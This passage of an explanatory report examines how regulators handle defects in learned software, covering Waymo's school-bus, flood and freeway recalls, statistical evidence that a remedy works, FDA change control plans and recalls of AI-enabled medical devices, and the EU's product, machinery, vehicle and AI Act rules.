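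A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a reasonable feature acted on a bad prediction, much as the Cruise car pulled over because its software had recorded the wrong kind of impact. Presumably nobody wrote an instruction to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo had already recalled software in early 2024 that, according to NHTSA, could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move.

As Waymo describes it, the repair changes the cars' priorities so that they should wait for a bus even if they wrongly conclude that they are blocking it. This is sensible because it can work even when the prediction is wrong, but the car must still recognise the bus and its signals. The repair wouldn't help if the car never stopped in the first place. The hotfix release also contained other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

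Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's form blank, but its filing explains the mechanism elsewhere and identifies the release that introduced it. The filing doesn't explain why the new method produced these bad predictions, which an outsider would need to know to guess where else it might fail. A car might, for example, move off too early while a tram is letting passengers out. Tesla's filing on the rolling stop, by contrast, listed every condition that had to hold for it to happen.

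The filing also mentions "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that Waymo's cars had occasionally done so before the August release. If so, a repair that only undid that release's effect would have returned the cars to the earlier rate, not zero.

### What happened after the hotfix

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place, and by 20 November the district had recorded five more violations. These violations are weak evidence about whether the remedy worked, because some of the cars involved may not have had the hotfix yet.

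The later violations are better evidence of whether the remedy worked. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24. At least one of the later violations apparently had a different cause, since the NTSB found that a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

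On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the remedy. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

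NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix. That shows Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, but not whether they did so less often. Suppose NHTSA counted 10 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 15 afterwards. If the 15 were spread over 30 school weeks, the rate fell from 1.1 a week to 0.5. If they all happened in the six school weeks up to mid-January, it rose to 2.5. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because the agency marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

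Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras that catch passing cars. But other districts may miss violations, and the period includes the summer holidays. The reply also implies that citations continued for some months after the hotfix. Unless they then stopped by luck, they probably stopped because of something Waymo did later, which would mean the remedy in the filing was not enough by itself.

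### Restricting where the cars drive

A company can also deal with a dangerous behaviour by keeping its cars away from the scenes that trigger it. Waymo has done this in several recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a bus's signals were still on | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not stop | Restrictions based on weather and maps, with a permanent remedy to follow |
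| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed construction zones and continued at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving, then a software update |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | No freeway trips for now |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Apparently a software update made before the filing |

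The flood recall began with a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so no recent release seems to have introduced this weakness. Waymo left the cause field blank in this report too.

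A restriction has several advantages over retraining. It works at once, it can't disturb the car's behaviour elsewhere, and it can be applied without explaining the failure. It is also a written rule that anyone with access to the map and settings can check. Its weakness is that someone has to know in advance where the danger will be. Weather forecasts help with storms, but they can't predict a flood from a burst water main.

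NHTSA told Waymo to amend its flood filing because the filing didn't describe the remedy, so the agency evidently regards the restriction as a stopgap. One could argue that a permanent restriction is a complete cure, because an automated driving system only has to be safe within its operating conditions, and a taxi company that narrows those conditions mainly loses some of its own business. The argument is weaker for privately owned cars, because the restriction takes away something the owners paid for.

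The construction-zone recall shows what can happen when a company relaxes a restriction. On 11 April, a Waymo car in the Phoenix area drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee started reviewing these events the next day, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. According to the filing, as quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. These two faults are different and would probably need different repairs.

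*Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA's letter of 17 June, described the remedy as still under development, with freeway driving restricted in the meantime. A later recall listing, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives 16 June as the start of a software update to detect such zones and avoid entering them. Waymo's cars were back on freeways by the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them.

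California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo soon ended freeway trips nationwide and filed the two November recalls within days of the ban.

Waymo filed a new recall for the closed lanes, and the new filing may well describe a different fault from the one in June. But a road worker would see the same behaviour in a car that drives through the cones in May and one that does it in October. The more narrowly a company defines a defect, the more easily it can show that it has fixed it. The hand-signal recall raises a similar question because, as in the school-bus incidents, the cars stopped and then moved off too soon. No public evidence links the causes of the two problems.

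Restrictions also have drawbacks. A taxi that can't use freeways spends more time on city streets, where there are more pedestrians. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent updates were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The ban would have pushed many riders into cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But Waymo could have offered something narrower, such as avoiding roads with bus stops when the buses run. More violations followed, so its confidence seems to have been premature.

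### How many clean encounters are enough

A company that wants to lift a restriction needs evidence that the repaired software works. Suppose the repaired car has a chance p of failing each time it meets a stopped school bus. If the encounters are independent, the calculation is the same as for the bracket maker's samples, and n clean encounters rule out a failure rate of p with 95 percent confidence when

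(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n has to be about 3/p. After n encounters without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

This helps explain why the parking-lot test in Austin could prove little. If each of Waymo's two cars had met a bus every three minutes for four hours, there would have been 160 encounters. Even if the cars had handled all of them correctly, their true failure rate could still have been nearly 2 percent.

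Any failure along the way raises the requirement.

| Failures observed | Encounters needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A large fleet can reach such numbers. If 3,000 cars each meet a stopped school bus once every four school days, the fleet collects 750 encounters a day and reaches 30,000 in 40 school days. By then Waymo may have released new software, and strictly speaking the count starts again, but the old evidence is still somewhat useful if the new release behaves the same way when engineers replay the earlier encounters.

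Showing that a remedy has helped takes fewer encounters. If the cars failed 6 times in 10,000 encounters before the repair, then 5,000 encounters without a failure are enough, because the old software would have failed three times on average in that many. Waymo might also want to show that its cars do better than people, and its Safety Board considered human drivers' rates when it decided on the recall. Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If each of the 519 buses makes 20 stops a day for 180 days, and five cars meet it at each stop, drivers there fail about once in 1,300 encounters. About 4,000 encounters without a failure would then show that Waymo does better.

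A better safety record than human drivers have may be a good reason to keep the cars on the road, but it doesn't show that the defect is gone. A frozen model's failures can also be concentrated in one place, as some of Tesla's were at the junction in Joppa. A car that misreads the signals at one school bus stop may do so every morning, endangering the same children each time.

That concentration also undermines the formula, which assumes independent encounters. Waymo's failures in construction zones came in clusters of five, seven and three, each on a single day. Thirty thousand failure-free encounters at 200 bus stops are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread over 20,000 stops.

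Testing only the known trigger takes fewer trials than testing every kind of encounter. Suppose the failure happens only when a second bus is waiting behind the school bus, which is the case in 1 percent of encounters. If the software fails in 1 percent of those, it fails in one of every 10,000 encounters overall. About 300 two-bus encounters without a failure would be enough to rule out a higher rate, and Waymo could stage them in a parking lot. These tests would not cover the other 99 percent of encounters, so they could confirm the repair but would miss a new fault that appears elsewhere.

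All these calculations also assume that the company notices every failure. If a car doesn't recognise a school bus, its log may not record that there was one. The cameras on Austin's buses are valuable because they record the passing car whatever its software detected.

### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it easy to run large numbers of tests. Engineers can replay every recorded encounter with the new release, then vary the light, the traffic and the position of the bus. If the simulated car fails and the simulator is realistic, they have found a problem without endangering anyone. They can also look for new faults caused by the repair. For example, a car taught to wait for flashing lights might wait indefinitely behind a broken-down school bus and block a fire engine, the kind of obstruction the original feature was meant to prevent.

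Clean simulated runs are much weaker evidence. A million of them would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only inside the simulator. Suppose the old software failed 6 times in 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator can reproduce the causes of only five of those failures. A release that never fails in simulation could still fail once in 10,000 encounters on the road. The January 2026 incident shows how this could happen, because a simulation of the car alone would not include a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer.

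If engineers retrain the model on recordings of all 12 cited violations, it will probably pass those 12 scenes whether or not it has learned to wait for school buses in general. They should keep some of the recordings out of training and use them only for the test. They could also leave out of training all the incidents at certain stops, or in one city, to check whether the repair works in places missing from the training data.

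Simulation is therefore best for deciding whether a release is ready for the road, and road data is best for confirming that it works there. If Waymo's cars are barred from freeways, they can't collect clean encounters with closed lanes. Test cars with a human driver ready to brake could collect them where the authorities allow it, but 50 cars each passing four closures a night would need 150 nights to reach 30,000.

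### The query on Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA opened its query on the Autopilot remedy in April 2024 and, more than two and a half years later, does not appear to have announced a result. As with Waymo, a high completion rate did not show whether the remedy had worked.

The Autopilot remedy is easier to inspect than Waymo's but harder to evaluate. It consists largely of alerts and suspensions, and a test driver who looks away can find out in minutes whether the car gives the alert. It is harder to establish whether alerts keep two million owners attentive over months of driving, because owners may learn to ignore or evade them. NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update for similar drivers on similar roads. The 20 crashes that the agency cited when it opened the query are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven.

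The school-bus query should be simpler. Waymo owns all the cars and can count their encounters with school buses, and nobody disputes what the cars should do. That makes better reporting possible. For each software release, a company could state how often its cars encountered the situation named in the recall and how often they failed to handle it correctly, and NHTSA could compare those figures with records from bus cameras.

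Waymo may be open to some change of this kind. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies update over time. If Waymo means that it should have to file fewer recalls, the school-bus case is a poor argument for that change, because the filing gave the public a date and a stated remedy to judge the later incidents against.

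## Recalls and approved changes for machines, medical devices and consumer goods

American vehicle law lets a company release new driving software without federal approval, so NHTSA usually acts only after problems appear on the road. By contrast, a company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a medical device, and to make any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

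Suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The model is frozen, but the company wants to retrain it every year. If every version needed its own application, improvements would reach hospitals later. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes its future changes when it applies to sell the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

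### Approving the retraining in advance

According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. The X-ray company might plan to retrain on new images from the same kinds of machine, to raise the model's sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs it finds) from 90 to 93 percent. It also states how often it will update the model, whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
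2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test the result and deliver the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

The FDA reviews the method the X-ray company will use to produce next year's parameters and the test those parameters will have to pass. It can't review the parameters themselves, as it could a new written rule, because they don't exist yet.

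The model's developers must not see the test images, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. The company sets the pass mark in advance, then compares the retrained model with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the original prevents a slow decline. If each version were compared only with the one before it and could lose up to 2 points of sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent without failing a test.

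If the model fails testing, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. The FDA expects the company to monitor how the device performs after a release, and suggests that it consider when it would return to an earlier version.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and its summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three elements. The guidance is advice, although the statute behind it is binding. Officials stressed in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional, and a company can still apply separately for each significant change.

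The FDA will also consider plans for continual learning, and recommends that companies set limits on what automatic updates can change. This is more permissive than the draft Annex 22, which would bar continually learning models from critical uses in drug manufacturing.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. In one example, a company retrains a patient monitor to detect dangerous instability more reliably, then unexpectedly finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The company may not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

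In another example, a company makes a change its plan allows but departs from the planned method. It retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, but has to define the correct answers by a different standard than the one in its plan. That also requires a new application. A skin-lesion program may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it may not start using heat images or advising patients directly.

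Changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

### A loss that the average hides

Suppose the X-ray company retrains its model on images that include few patients over 80, then tests it on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs.

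| Patients | X-rays | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| 80 and over | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 907 (90.7%) |

The new version passes if the plan only requires that overall sensitivity does not fall, but it fails and is not released if the plan sets a separate limit for older patients. The FDA asks companies to consider which high-risk groups they need to evaluate, but this is one of many questions, and the company may not have thought of age.

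The number of older patients in the test also matters. With 100 of them, the margin of error on the 70 percent figure is about 9 points either way, so the decline is clear. With 20, the margin would be about 20 points, and the company could easily attribute the result to chance.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI-enabled medical devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 to see how often they had been recalled. They also used the agency's public summaries to record whether each device had no reported clinical validation, validation on existing data, or a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

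The study found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3 percent of those examined. The total came to 182 because many devices had more than one recall, and a recall that covered several devices was counted once for each. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182, and delayed or lost functions for 44. At the end of the study, 108 were still unresolved.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance. That is about double the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI-enabled devices have used. The route is open to products substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not require prospective tests on people. About 3.4 percent of the AI-enabled devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five, so the yearly risk of a first recall was highest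 in the first year.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, but the study did not test this.

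These figures are weaker evidence about learned behaviour than they seem. A recall of an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with its model. Of the 182 recalls, 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, and a measurement error can come from a sensor. A company may also have validated its device even if the public summary does not mention it. Most importantly, the study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and a company would often repair a trained model through such an update. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

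A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 of them were recalled, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures resemble the earlier result. Companies recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent of those without one and 7.2 percent of those with no information about one.

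After adjustment for other features, missing information raised the recall rate by an estimated 39 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 16 percent reduction to a 252 percent increase. Recall rates differed most clearly between software built into equipment (12.1 percent of devices) and software sold alone (2.1 percent). Hardware may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of poor validation.

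In Ren and colleagues' data, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of problems with use, compared with 11 for software operation and 10 for output. They also write that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but these counts don't establish that, because a device may have been recalled for a reason other than the reported problem.

### The European layers

In the European Union, the applicable safety law depends on the product. National authorities order most recalls, whichever law applies.

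| Law | Products | What it requires for learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer goods, where no more specific law covers the risk | The safety assessment covers any ability to evolve, learn or predict |
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Machines, including most robots | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | Prior approval of changes that could affect safety or performance, for devices that need outside assessment |
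| Vehicle type approval | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | Prior approval of updates that affect an approved system |
| AI Act, from 2 August 2028 for AI in products | High-risk AI, including many medical devices | Corrective action, and a new assessment after a substantial modification |

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a company that finds its product dangerous must correct the problem, warn consumers and tell the authorities. If it recalls the product, it must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Those remedies also apply to consumer products with their own safety law, such as home robots. An authority must order a recall if a product poses a serious risk that no other measure can remove.

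The regulation defines a recall as a measure to get the product back from the consumer. Read literally, this excludes an update over the internet, which is only a corrective measure. The AI Act's definition is wider and includes disabling a system. Tesla's three software recalls might therefore not have counted as recalls under the consumer rules, although the duty to remove the danger would have been the same. American law on consumer goods puts more weight on speed. A company generally has 24 hours to report information suggesting that a defect could create a substantial hazard.

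The Machinery Regulation is the most specific about learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, the maker can't certify it alone and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. This requirement doesn't apply to a model with no safety function, such as one that only decides how to fold laundry.

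It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen model. The term suggests a machine that changes in use, but on that reading most trained models would fall outside the rule, even though they raise much the same difficulty for an assessor.

The regulation also requires such machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The records are meant for authorities, so a maker may resist handing them to an injured person. But if the machine could not record the data at all, the liability Directive's presumption of a defect would probably help that person.

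### Approving automated driving

Europe reviews cars before they go on sale. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping, and an EU regulation of 2022 covers fully automated vehicles. Under both, an approval authority examines the maker's safety evidence and tests the system. UN Regulation 156 extends this to updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must determine whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the release. Authorities can also demand a recall later, and the European Commission can order one itself.

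Waymo began sending out its school-bus hotfix within a week of deciding on it. Under the European rules, it might have had to wait for an authority to approve it. The authority would also have had a chance to stop the August release that caused the problem, but it could well have missed the fault, as Waymo's own checks evidently did.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The AI Act applies directly to the X-ray model but largely not to vehicles. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, its provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

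The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the Act exempts changes planned in the first assessment. Describing the yearly retraining in that assessment could therefore serve much the same purpose as an American change control plan.

These duties are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. The Council approved the package in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed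 the requirements.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules matters less for patients because the medical device rules already apply. An X-ray model on sale before August 2028 will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that, and retraining could count as such a change.

### The X-ray model after release

Suppose the company's plan had no separate limit for older patients, and the new version reaches hospitals in both America and Europe.

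| Moment | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company runs the tests in its plan. Without a plan, it needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety. | The notified body approves the change if it could affect safety or performance. |
| The company discovers the problem | It corrects or recalls the device, and reports this to the FDA within 10 working days if it acted to reduce a health risk. | It reports the corrective action to the national authority, beforehand unless the matter is urgent, and sends hospitals a safety notice. |
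| It learns that a patient has suffered serious harm | It reports within 30 days. | It reports within 15 days, or 10 if the patient died or deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. |
| Before a repaired version | It follows the plan if the repair fits it, and otherwise may need a new submission. | The notified body may have to approve the repair. |

From August 2028, the AI Act could also require a report about fundamental rights if the model's poorer performance for older patients amounts to unlawful discrimination. Injuries from medical devices will still be reported under the device rules.

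All of these duties after release depend on somebody noticing the defect. If the hospitals see 50 collapsed lungs a month in patients over 80, the old version would miss about 5 and the new one misses about 15. That difference is too large to be chance, so a company that checks its results by age could find the problem within a month if the hospitals send back the radiologists' final findings. A company that monitors only the overall figure will see a slight improvement.

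### Approval first or recall afterwards

Approval protects the first patients. A recall can protect only those who come after the fault is found, but it can draw on evidence from real use. The FDA uses both, and a device with an authorised plan can still be recalled.

The best defense of change control plans is that a good one tests widely enough to catch faults nobody predicted. Critics can argue that nobody can foresee every fault a model might learn, and the X-ray example supports them, since the company followed its plan and the patients were still worse off. But a limit for each age group would have caught that fault without anyone guessing the cause.

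Testing more groups has a price, however. If a company tests 20 groups and each test has a 5 percent chance of failing a sound model, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%,

if the tests are independent. A company can set stricter thresholds for declaring a failure, but it then needs more patients in each group to catch a real decline. Some groups will be too small for that, or nobody will think of them, which is why monitoring has to continue after approval. Lee and colleagues suggest going further, with clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

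The opposite complaint is that approval delays urgent repairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. If reviewing the repaired X-ray model took three months, the unrepaired version would miss about 30 extra older patients during that time.

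The company could avoid that by going back to the old version, but it would then miss more collapsed lungs in younger patients. If the hospitals also see 450 such cases a month, the old version would find about 13 fewer of them, and 10 more in older patients. The sensible stopgap is a written rule that sends X-rays of patients over 80 to the old version and everyone else's to the new one. An engineer could write this rule in an afternoon, but it might fall outside the plan and need a new submission. Companies could prepare by including such rules, and the conditions for using them, in their original plans.

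Approval can also limit an injured person's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims about the safety of devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, including most AI-enabled devices, generally lack that protection, so people injured by them can usually still sue.

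Some of these rules are still changing. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor it after release (FDA, 2026). It is hard to write a short list of specific, testable changes for a model that can answer almost any question.

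Some hospitals build and retrain their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. A hospital can compare a model's output with its own patients' outcomes sooner than an outside company can, but it may have too few patients over 80, for example, to notice that the model works poorly for them.
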